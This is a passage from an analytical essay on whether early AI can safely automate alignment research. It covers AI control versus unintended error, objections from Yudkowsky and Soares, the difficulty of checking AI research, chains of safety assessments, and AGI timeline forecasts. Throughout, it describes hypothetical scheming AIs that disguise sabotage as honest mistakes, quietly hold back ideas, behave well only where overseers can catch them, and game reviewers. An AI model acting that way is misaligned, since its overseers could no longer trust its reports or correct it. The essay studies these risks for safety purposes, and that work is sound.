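The dispute would be much easier to settle if researchers knew how often AIs at the level of human experts scheme when they do research, and how often their sincere work is badly wrong. Both are hard to measure, partly because a scheming AI would want its false results to look like honest mistakes. A large amount of apparent slop is therefore weaker evidence against scheming than it seems. Success in other fields wouldn't settle the dispute either, since Wentworth expects the same AIs to make breakthroughs wherever people can easily check the answer and still produce slop about alignment.

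### Size, tractability and order

Even if Wentworth is right about where most of the risk lies, it doesn't follow that most of the effort should go there. Suppose that scheming by early AI accounts for 5 percentage points of the total risk of catastrophe, and unintended error in its alignment work accounts for 20. A control programme that halves the risk from scheming would reduce the total by 2.5 points. A programme aimed at error would do slightly better than that if it cut the risk from error by 15% (3 points), but worse if it cut it by only 10% (2 points).

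Because the risk from error is four times as large as the risk that control addresses, control has to achieve more than four times the proportional reduction to lower total risk by more for the same effort. That is possible. Redwood thinks developers can control early systems without a fundamental breakthrough, while Wentworth attributes much of the risk from error to a lack of deep understanding, which may take a long time to acquire.

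The two programmes have so far worked independently. But one commenter suggested that control might be five or ten times less important than dealing with slop and still be necessary, because developers must eventually solve both problems to get careful, useful work from early AI. For instance, a scheming AI could ruin the programme on error if that programme relies on AI labour.

Let $b$ be the share of cases in which scheming would ruin the programme on error, and suppose that control halves this share, just as it halves the risk from scheming. The savings, in percentage points, are then

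$$\text{control alone} = 2.5, \qquad \text{error alone} = 3(1-b), \qquad \text{both} = 2.5 + 3\left(1-\frac{b}{2}\right).$$

| Share of cases in which scheming ruins the work on error | Control alone | Work on error alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.75 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |

In the last row, control is a strict precondition, so work on error achieves nothing without it. A developer already working on error would save 4 points by adding control, although scheming accounts for only 5. Even if control isn't a strict precondition, with these figures it is the better single choice whenever $b$ is above one-sixth, or about 17%. That threshold is near the top of the range that Wentworth finds sensible for successful scheming by early AI. But $b$ could also be higher than the chance of a catastrophe from scheming, since an AI could ruin the research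 just by quietly holding back its best ideas.

The dependence also runs the other way, because surviving early AI is of little use to people whom superintelligence then kills. Another commenter put numbers on Wentworth's model to show this. Let the risk be 10% in the early stage and 99% in the later one. The chance of surviving both is

$$(1-0.10)(1-0.99) = 0.9\%.$$

The commenter assumed that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of getting through either stage. Spending it on control would cut the early risk to 5% and raise the overall chance of survival to 0.95%. Spending it on aligning superintelligence would cut the later risk to 98% and raise the overall chance to 1.8%.

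The commenter concluded that both were well worth a billion dollars and that the model was therefore not an argument against control. That conclusion is fair if money is plentiful. But by the same figures, work on superintelligence gains eighteen times as much, which supports Wentworth if the two kinds of work compete for the same few researchers.

The result depends heavily on the 99% figure for the later risk. If that risk were 20%, the same spending would gain about 4 points through control and 8 through work on superintelligence, which is only a twofold advantage for the latter. People therefore have less reason to care about control if they think the later stage is more hopeless.

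### Whether alignment would catch up

A critic in the comments on Wentworth's essay stressed that AI would also speed up capabilities research, a drawback Leike had named. In that case, safe early AI might not help alignment catch up at all.

Shlegeris answered that this is a general argument against anything that gives AI developers more options, though he didn't think that made it wrong. He still thought it was a good bet to develop methods that let people use AI more safely for a given amount of useful work. The critic replied that misalignment might be an obvious obstacle to making money from AI, in which case removing it would give companies a stronger reason to build smarter systems.

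How much this work speeds up capabilities research depends on which problem researchers solve. Getting more work out of an honest AI helps capabilities and alignment research alike. Stopping a scheming AI from sabotaging its work speeds up capabilities research only if the AI would have sabotaged that too. One commenter expected this kind of control to favour safety, because a schemer would hold back more on safety research. Another wasn't sure, because a future superintelligence might be as dangerous to today's AIs as to people, so a schemer that couldn't align its successor might want to slow capabilities research too. But capabilities research has clearer measures of success, so the AI would find it harder to hold back there unnoticed.

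The earlier example of the race shows how much this could matter. At human speed, alignment was twenty years away and superintelligence was ten years away. If AI makes capabilities research ten times faster, superintelligence is one year away. The table shows how long people would have to pause capabilities research for alignment to be finished at the same time as superintelligence, assuming they could keep using the existing AI for alignment during the pause.

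| How AI affects alignment research | Time alignment needs | Pause needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers don't use it | 20 years | 19 years |
| It schemes and holds back, giving a fivefold speed-up | 4 years | 3 years |
| It works properly, giving a tenfold speed-up | 2 years | 1 year |

In each of these cases, a safe and useful AI makes the necessary pause much shorter but doesn't win the race. One critic said control would look better if its supporters explicitly included a pause in the strategy. A defender replied that supporters already do something close to this. Redwood advises companies to delay building wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker systems can solve the critical problems.

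Whether safe early AI helps alignment research catch up with capabilities research depends on how much it speeds up each, whether a scheming AI would hold back more on safety work, and how companies divide their AI labour between the two. Companies' choices affect that division as much as the technology does. Some critics also worry that well-controlled early AI would cause fewer frightening incidents, giving people less reason to stop AI development.

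### Too dangerous to trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a more basic objection to using AI to solve alignment in chapter 11 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a human-level AI couldn't solve alignment, and would say so if it were honest. An AI that could solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and they think nobody should build or trust an AI like that before solving alignment.

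The argument compares the level of ability an AI needs to solve alignment with the level at which it could disempower humanity if it tried. If the first level is lower, people can use an AI they don't trust, provided they keep it under control. If it is higher, the AI's motives must already be good, and giving it good motives is the problem people wanted it to solve.

In an exchange that began in late 2022, Soares explained why he expects AI that can do useful research to be dangerous as well. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. The two men considered a deliberately gentle way to train an automated alignment researcher. Developers would train a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020, to predict text until it could do the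 work of a top alignment researcher, here called Alice. They would then train it with about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to act exactly as Alice would. Both men agreed that a perfect copy of Alice would be safe, because Alice is a decent person.

Soares doubted that a model could copy Alice well enough. At the frontier of research, Alice does things nobody has done before, so a model can't predict her next step from similar cases. It has to learn more general habits, such as working out what the goal is, gaining knowledge and options, and removing obstacles. These habits help with almost any goal, including bad ones. The training text is full of people using them, and an AI that gets them slightly wrong will notice that it is making less progress and correct itself.

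Decency is harder to learn from the same text. An Alice who secretly wanted to conquer the world would behave much like the real one in most everyday situations, because murdering strangers for their money wouldn't help her. The model can therefore predict Alice well without learning her values, and nothing later corrects the mistake if it gets them wrong.

Good research also involves asking what one is really trying to achieve, and an AI that does this may change its goals. Soares thought that a model without any of these habits would make moves that looked like Alice's but made no progress. He was about 85% confident in the overall difficulty.

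Karnofsky thought this could happen but was much less likely than Soares believed, at least with some imaginable training methods. He said that if the gentle method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, the first powerful systems might turn out safe by luck, and extra effort could improve the odds. If the chance was 10% or less, he said, people would need a large advance in understanding AI's inner workings, in checks and balances, or in training.

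They agreed that a harsher method, in which developers push an AI to do creative things beyond human ability and reward it mostly for results, would train the AI to seek power and to avoid bad behaviour only where its overseers could catch it. This agreement matters more now than it did in 2022, because developers have come to rely heavily on rewarding results, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. Current training is therefore too far from the gentle method to support Karnofsky's optimism.

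### Whether a useful level lies below the dangerous one

Critics usually reply that Yudkowsky and Soares set the required level of capability too high. Carlsmith puts it at the level of top human experts. A more modest proposal requires only agents that people can trust with year-long machine-learning projects. If developers train agents on such projects and then give them similar ones, the agents never suddenly gain unfamiliar power. Running a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher also would not by itself make them untrustworthy.

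Sceptics object that using early AI for alignment research assumes a first trustworthy AI researcher, which nobody yet has. An agent that could do a year of original research would also need general problem-solving ability, so it could reason about why it was doing the work and what else it could do. And if alignment needs a few brilliant ideas, a lot of competent research may not produce them.

The replies are stronger when the AI has a smaller job. An AI that had to solve alignment for superintelligence in one go might well need abilities beyond any human's. Aligning a slightly more capable successor, or finding faults in existing methods, would take less ability. Better safeguards raise the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous, while speed and large numbers of copies lower it. An AI with the skill of one human expert may therefore be far more dangerous than that expert.

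The AI might also be above the dangerous level of ability and still be safe, because its motives were good enough for the job. Any plan that ends in handoff depends on this. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that current methods can't give an AI good enough motives, but that is a separate claim, which doesn't follow from the level of ability the job requires. A Lawfare review of their book lists the difficulty of alignment as one of three questions they don't conclusively settle. Another is what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI, which is when a safely usable system would have to do its work.

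Jan Leike expects that period to help. He told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally along with their models, since progress has come in many small steps. Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be enough time. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argues that AIs will be able to help with capabilities long before they can help with alignment. If so, companies could pass the dangerous level of capability before their AIs became useful for safety.

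Even if AI systems became useful well before they became dangerous, this would help only if developers stopped before the dangerous level. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that there is no visible way for everyone to limit themselves to safe, weak problems. A careful company could stop at a useful, controllable system, but its rivals might continue.

Knowing two levels of ability would help to decide this dispute. The first is the lowest level at which an AI makes progress on alignment that independent experts later confirm. The second is the lowest level at which an AI told to defeat its developer's safeguards succeeds in a realistic test. If the first is clearly below the second, the objection is much weaker for that kind of alignment work.

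Researchers could also test whether successive models learn to pursue goals in unfamiliar situations faster than they learn to behave well there, as Soares predicts. A weak model that behaved badly would support the prediction and probably do little harm. Good behaviour would be only modest evidence against it, because Soares expects a model to behave well wherever its overseers can catch it misbehaving.

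## Whether alignment research done by AI can be checked

Independent experts can confirm an AI's progress on alignment only if they can tell good alignment work from bad. Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research treats the difficulty of doing this as a separate problem from scheming. An AI with no hidden goal might still favour ideas its judges already like, find a way to score well without doing good work, or produce work its judges can't evaluate. Carlsmith thinks the risk of such failures is much greater for some kinds of research than for others.

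### Experiments, proofs and arguments

In some fields, people judge work mainly by whether a number went up. Capabilities researchers, for example, often judge a new training method by whether it improves a model's score at predicting text. Most science is less clear-cut. Biologists ask whether an experiment was well designed and which explanation best fits the results, and they can disagree about both. Carlsmith still thinks people have a good record of judging such work, because new experiments keep correcting scientists' ideas and because people are fairly good at telling whether a piece of mathematics is right. Fields with less access to experiments have more trouble. Economists, for example, often have to rely on existing data.

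Carlsmith uses the term *conceptual research* for work that people have to judge before they can test it by experiment or check it by formal proof. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future are typical examples. Relativity doesn't count, even though it was a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. In conceptual fields people can only think and argue, and their disagreements tend to last.

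Alignment research includes both experimental and conceptual work. Researchers have tested whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways, and whether auditors can find a goal deliberately hidden in a model. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers are unusually well placed to do such work, because they can examine a model's insides as well as its behaviour, run experiments at computer speed, and often use less computing power than capabilities researchers need. Conceptual work includes identifying new threats, working out what it means for a system to have goals, criticising plans that nobody can try yet, and judging the overall risk from many experimental results.

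The boundary between empirical and conceptual research is less clear than this suggests. One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it underrated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. The reader had looked up how long various neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release, and found very different numbers. Anyone using such numbers first has to work out what each experiment measured. Empirical alignment research needs the same kind of judgement, so checking it is not easy, though it is easier than checking conceptual research.

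### Judging the research and judging the researcher

A reader can judge a string theory textbook's accuracy by trying to follow the physics or by looking into the authors' reputation and the review process. In practice, most judgements combine the two. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's long and consistent alibi, partly because few people could invent one like it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence, because a superintelligence could easily invent it.

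Reviewers of a colleague's research usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, so they mostly look for honest mistakes. They may have no such reason with an AI, in which case the same review gives them less assurance. People know more about how a human researcher's proposal came about, which weakens Leike's reply that those who can't recognise a sound proposal from an AI couldn't safely adopt one from a human either.

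Developers can look for similar evidence about an AI by studying its internal workings, or by testing how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can mark physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three. They can train an AI on difficulty one and test it on difficulty two. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on difficulty three. A scheming AI would defeat this test by working honestly wherever people could mark the answers.

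### Using experiments to automate the rest

Carlsmith mainly hopes that developers can automate empirical alignment research first, then use a great deal of it to learn how to supervise AIs that do conceptual research. He doesn't think this is circular, because developers can build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves. He is also cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP doesn't require any major conceptual advance that people couldn't test.

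He suggests several experiments that an automated workforce could run in large numbers:

- Keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. Then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can use the AI and a proposed method of supervision to reproduce those results.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether the method helps those people notice.
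- Ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ends.
- Build a simple simulated society, have AIs predict its future, and run it forward to see who was right.

In each case the researchers know the answer, or can find it out, while the people being tested can't. That lets the researchers measure whether a supervision method helps.

Companies will want such methods too, since they need to judge business strategies and drug research that nobody can score quickly. Carlsmith takes only a little comfort from this, because a company that misjudges a dangerous AI may not be able to try again, as it usually could with an ordinary product. The methods might also come too late, if companies automate capabilities research first and turn to the other sciences only after AI has become far more powerful. In a reply to a reader, he agreed that capabilities research may be easier to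 automate than alignment research.

### What to automate first

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and *direct alignment work*. The two kinds of research study how to make AI systems better behaved, while direct work is the engineering that improves actual systems. For instance, an AI might inspect training data for material that would teach bad habits, or supervise another model during training.

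Cotton-Barratt also draws the line between empirical and conceptual research in a slightly different place from Carlsmith. Cotton-Barratt counts designing a test of honesty as conceptual, because somebody has to decide what honesty means and what would reveal it, and counts running the test a thousand times with different training methods as empirical. Researchers today do both together, and designing the test is often the hardest part, but AI may automate running tests long before it automates designing them.

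Cotton-Barratt sees little reason to hurry the automation of empirical alignment research, because it overlaps so heavily with capabilities research. It is more useful to prepare for a large number of automated experiments by deciding what they should measure. Cotton-Barratt would also try to speed up the automation of conceptual research by collecting examples of good work to train on and building benchmarks, despite some worry that the same ability could contribute to dangerous technologies.

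Better measures matter because automated researchers will optimise heavily for whatever measures they have. People might be better at designing a sensible training process than at measuring how aligned the resulting model is. Cotton-Barratt points out that, in that case, a developer that used AI to maximise the score on its best alignment measure could end up with a worse model than one that followed its best guess about how to train.

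Direct alignment work could eventually go much further than inspecting data. An AI that was honest and cared enough about being aligned might review proposed changes to itself and accept only those it thought would make it more aligned. This would apply all of its intelligence to the problem, but the developer would first have to be confident that the AI was honest and cared enough. The uncertainty about the Basin of Good Deference also applies here.

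Cotton-Barratt thinks empirical and direct work can keep AI systems safe enough to avoid catastrophe for a while, which counts as "not losing". Winning means automating conceptual research well, because AI could then work out how to do everything else and how confident to be in the results. This explains well why safely usable AI is an intermediate goal, but most of the difficulty is in automating conceptual research well, since people would have to know that the research was sound.

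### A chain of safety assessments

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about how a developer could be badly wrong about that, even with honest AIs. All four authors were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

They describe bootstrapping as a series of numbered agents. Agent 0 must be free of scheming. People and many copies of Agent N then study Agent N+1 and write a safety assessment estimating the probability that it is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts Agent N+1 to work, including on the assessment of Agent N+2. Like Clymer's plan, this one relies on each agent being only slightly more capable than the last.

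Because Agent N+1 will join the research, the assessment also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge its work well enough to assess Agent N+2. If they can't, the chain of assessments would fail even if Agent N+1 were honest, though with less harm than if it were scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on a failure in which the agents are honest and the research looks convincing, so the developer confidently deploys a misaligned successor. Wentworth's story about slop ends in much the same way, but Bowkis and colleagues explain in more detail where the errors would come from and why checking might miss them. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail: Agent 0 might scheme and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the developer would at least know it had no solution and could stop.

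### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear standard of success that experts agree on, while a *fuzzy* task does not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus, though hardly anyone could say exactly what makes it one.

Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task *hard to supervise* if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A developer can cancel out most random mistakes by taking the majority view of several judges, but adding more judges won't correct a bias they all share.

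Alignment research has several tasks of this kind. Developers can't safely run the decisive test on a powerful AI, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests or signals from its internal workings. Somebody then has to judge from the results how the AI would behave with real power. Somebody also has to decide which lines of research deserve more effort and how to combine many uncertain results into one estimate of risk.

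At an early stage of automation, people would still make most of these judgements. The agents would run experiments, while people set the direction and wrote the safety assessments. Later the agents would invent new measures and write the assessments themselves, and people would be more like a funding body that reads reports and decides where the money goes.

Even the early stage involves judgement. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, how to read an ambiguous response and how to present what it found. These choices affect what the experiment shows. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) avoided part of this problem in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* by giving AI agents faults to fix that public benchmarks already measure. The benchmarks show whether a fix raised the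 score, but people still have to judge how much the score matters.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Current models cheat on some difficult tasks and oversell unfinished work. People can catch many of these errors fairly easily today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to change as developers give agents tasks whose results are harder to check. Human researchers make mistakes too, but the paper gives several reasons why reviewers might miss more of the mistakes an AI makes.

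Training can make an AI's errors harder to detect. If developers reward an AI for research that people approve of, it learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, but the training does not discourage the others. Suppose human researchers make 100 errors in a year and reviewers catch 90. An AI trained on the reviewers' approval makes only 30 errors, but the reviewers catch just 5. The AI looks far more careful than the people, yet it leaves 25 errors undetected instead of 10. This hypothetical example shows why a fall in the number of known errors is poor evidence of reliability.

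An AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might notice the file name. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so an agent could reveal a test through its writing style, which a reviewer wouldn't think to check.

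The quantity of research done by AI also makes it harder to check, and errors can spread. If an agent proposes a flawed measure of honesty and other agents then spend months improving models' scores on it, the flaw affects all of their work. Much later, aligning superintelligence might depend on ideas that people can't follow at all, in which case human review would help little.

These reasons don't all apply equally to early systems. People can probably follow most arguments from an AI at the level of human experts, and the pressure to please reviewers matters less where the reward comes from experiments rather than reviewers' opinions. Reviewers of AI research can also often rerun the whole experiment with few resources, an advantage that Bowkis and colleagues don't discuss. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research *could* contain more errors after review than human research does,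 and they don't estimate how many more.

### Ten good results and one bad assumption

Even if each paper is sound on its own, a developer can draw the wrong conclusion from all of them together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading, so together they would provide little more evidence than one paper.

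Bowkis and colleagues describe this effect only in words, but a calculation with made-up numbers shows how large it can be. Suppose a developer initially thinks its new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. The developer runs ten studies. A safe model passes each study with probability 0.8, and a scheming model with probability 0.4. The new model passes all ten.

If the studies are independent, each pass halves the odds of scheming, because 0.4 is half of 0.8. The odds start at 1 to 1, so after ten passes they are

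$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024},$$

and the probability that the model is scheming is 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies rest on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming model passes each study just as often as a safe one does. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is then

$$0.9 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 0.0108.$$

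A safe model passes all ten with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.1074$. The probability of scheming after ten passes is therefore

$$\frac{0.0108}{0.0108 + 0.1074} \approx 9\%.$$

The results are the same in both cases, but the remaining risk is more than ninety times as high in the second. A developer that overlooked the assumption would think the risk was one in a thousand when it was about one in eleven.

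| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

After about five studies that rely on the assumption, running more of them hardly helps. However many the developer runs, the chance that the model is scheming never falls below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Studies that don't rely on the assumption are far more valuable. If the model also passes three of those, each as informative as the others and independent of them, the chance falls from about 9% to a little over 1%.

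This resembles the case of misaligned models that can evade every audit, but here the doubt may be about a theory rather than any one test. The problem may also be hard to see, because the ten papers could use different methods and data, and none would have to contain a mistake that a reviewer could point to.

Copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes, and different models may share them too, since they may have learned from similar data or the same reward system. Human reviewers add biases of their own. Real cases are also more complicated than this example, which has one assumption with a known chance of being false. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem connected. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training to protect its goals, every paper that had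 ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

Safety engineers in other industries map how each piece of evidence depends on the others, which should help with the dependencies they know about. A developer could also ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, so that people have less to combine. But the developer would then have to trust the agent's judgement of which papers matter, which is also hard to supervise.

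### Why trial and error is not enough

Science has recovered from many errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. Mistakes have lasted longer in psychology, where ideas are harder to test conclusively.

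A test that would expose a mistake in alignment may itself cause a catastrophe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at Griffin's institute, describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. For example, giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but gives only indirect evidence of whether it will work in patients.

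Capabilities researchers have better intermediate sources of feedback than alignment researchers do. Griffin imagines a developer that wants an AI to make money. The developer can train the AI to trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally to raise the value of a company. The risk increases at each step, but the developer could usually try again even after a bad failure. A research idea may be hard to judge directly, but capabilities researchers can eventually judge it by benchmark scores. Alignment researchers can't safely wait for that kind of evidence about a superintelligence. If they train an AI on human approval instead, the feedback is safe to collect but doesn't measure whether the alignment research works.

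Griffin warns that if capabilities research keeps this advantage, automated alignment could fail even if the problem was solvable in principle.

Trial and error can still help, particularly near the start of the chain. If Agent 1 is misaligned but can't overpower its developer's safeguards, the developer may survive the mistake and learn that its safety assessment was wrong. Recovery becomes less likely as the agents become more capable, and hidden faults remain a problem, as they do with Clymer's small steps. Bowkis and colleagues add that researchers can so far test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people. These models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, so methods that work on them may not work on more capable models.

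### Learning from easier tasks

If people can't correct agents' mistakes afterwards, the agents have to do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. Training them directly on human judgements won't achieve that where those judgements are flawed. Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies.

One is *generalisation*, which means training an agent on related tasks that people can mark and relying on the skill to carry over. Suppose a developer wants an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. The developer might train the agent to predict how models will score on existing honesty tests. The two tasks look similar, and an agent that predicts the scores well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do.

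But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only have learned to predict bad tests. The developer chose this method because it couldn't judge the agent's new experiments, so it also can't check directly whether the skill has carried over. It needs either a theory good enough to predict when skills carry over or a better way to judge the hard task.

Some people expect that training AI on more tasks with checkable answers will make it good at everything else too. They can point out that models already write well, although nobody has an exact standard for that. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably and have used those judgements in training. On that view, a developer can learn little from a model's good writing about how an AI will do on tasks where people's judgements are wrong.

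### Breaking the judgement into parts

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which aims to improve the judgements themselves. Most methods divide a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides until they reach a single point on which the answer depends, and a person has to judge only that point.

Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with using this for safety assessments. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, a person might have to decide how much an experiment on a small model deliberately trained to deceive reveals about a much larger model without that training. Experts may well disagree, and if the answer is wrong, so is any assessment that relies on it. Dividing the question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

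The other problem is combining the answers. Debate works best for a chain of logic, in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct. But the answers in a safety assessment are probabilities, and they depend on one another in ways that may be hard to see. In the example of the ten studies, a different expert could correctly approve each study, and the total would still be wrong. Existing scalable oversight methods have no good way to handle this.

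A reader of Griffin's note described how checking alignment research done by AI might work in practice, and wouldn't "bet the world on it". One brilliant mathematician would confirm the mathematics and a team of engineers would confirm the design, but nobody would understand the whole argument, and the company's chief executive would have to take their word for it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer and other people can't, as Carlsmith also proposes. They also suggest testing directly whether agents can predict groups of related events. Finally, agents could condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. Researchers would score these studies by how well another agent, seeing only them, could predict the conclusions of the original research. This would make reviewing much easier, but it wouldn't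 remove a shared mistake, because a good summary would reproduce the wrong conclusions.

### How much of Carlsmith's hope survives

Carlsmith and the institute's researchers agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. The safety case for an alignment MVP is the argument that it is safe to use. Carlsmith concedes that this argument is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence. He hopes people can do this without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues show how easily people could make mistakes when combining the evidence.

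The objection is weakest for the first step in the chain, because a system at the level of human experts uses ideas that people can mostly follow, and people can still decide for themselves what the evidence means. The objection becomes stronger with every generation, as the evidence grows and agents do more of the judging. So a developer might reasonably trust an early system's research without much reason to believe that the same process will work five generations later. But shared assumptions are a danger even at the first step, since human assessors can overlook them too.

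Automated experiments can help with those assumptions once somebody has noticed them. If further experiments in the example above reduced the chance that the shared assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming after ten passes would fall from about 9% to about 1%. Carlsmith expects AI to do this sort of work well. But testing a given assumption is much easier than finding out what everyone has been assuming, which is conceptual work.

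His proposed experiments on oversight have a similar limit. They could show that a method helps physicists get string theory right, or helps people find planted mistakes. A method that failed these tests would be a poor choice for alignment, so the experiments are well worth running. But even after a method passed, someone would still have to judge whether questions about superintelligence are enough like questions about string theory. If they differ in a way nobody has thought of, more successes with string theory won't reveal it.

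When AI does alignment research, its findings that a model is dangerous are easier to check than its findings that a model is safe. If an agent reports that a new model deceives its users in a certain situation, people can recreate the situation and see whether it does. They may disagree about how realistic the situation is, but they don't have to combine a hundred uncertain results to learn that the model can deceive. A claim that the model is safe depends on how it would behave in all the situations nobody tried. Developers can therefore use AI to look for reasons to distrust a new model well before they can rely on AI to show that the model is safe.

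## Estimates of the time and risk involved

A developer needs time to look for those reasons and act on what it finds. How much time it has depends on when powerful systems arrive and how long it can pause once they do. Nobody can measure either in advance, so planners rely on expert forecasts and scenarios, in which researchers write out one possible future step by step.

### When human-level AI might arrive

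Forecasters define human-level AI differently, so two people who name the same year may be predicting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes two levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory. Legg would call a system minimal AGI if it passed a broad set of ordinary tasks and teams of people with full access to it then searched for months without finding a weak point.

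Shane Legg told an interviewer that he saw a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*).

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded the company, expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier that year he had said three to five. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to Legg's full AGI. To test for it, he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's spacing would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033, while Hassabis expects a similar system in about 2028 or 2029.

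The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a definition closer to alignment researchers' concerns. Its *Superhuman AI Researcher* is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect this to happen in 2027 unless developers choose to slow down considerably (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026).

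This milestone matters most for the plan to use early AI on alignment, because a company that reached it would no longer need people to advance capabilities. But the AI might not be any good at alignment. Since AI abilities are uneven, a company might reach the milestone before minimal AGI, with a system that was excellent at improving AI but worse than an ordinary person at some everyday task.

### How well forecasters have done

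The recent forecasting record gives little reason to dismiss these dates as hype, although they look very early. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only a little.

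The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the seven famous open ones on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected AI to have no large effects on output or employment by now.

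These errors aren't independent, so as evidence that everyone should move their dates earlier, they count as closer to one error than to dozens. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many forecasters expected it to return at least partly to the older, slower trend. It didn't, so they were wrong about many benchmarks at once for much the same reason.

Todd suggests a rough correction to company leaders' forecasts, because what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. The same correction would turn Hassabis's forecast of two to three years into two to nine. Nobody knows whether it holds over such a long period, but a good plan would work at both ends of that range.

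Forecasts also change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, had expected AI to replace software engineers at a leading company in late 2029. He moved that estimate to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August the group had improved its model, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo then gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group expected it in 2027.

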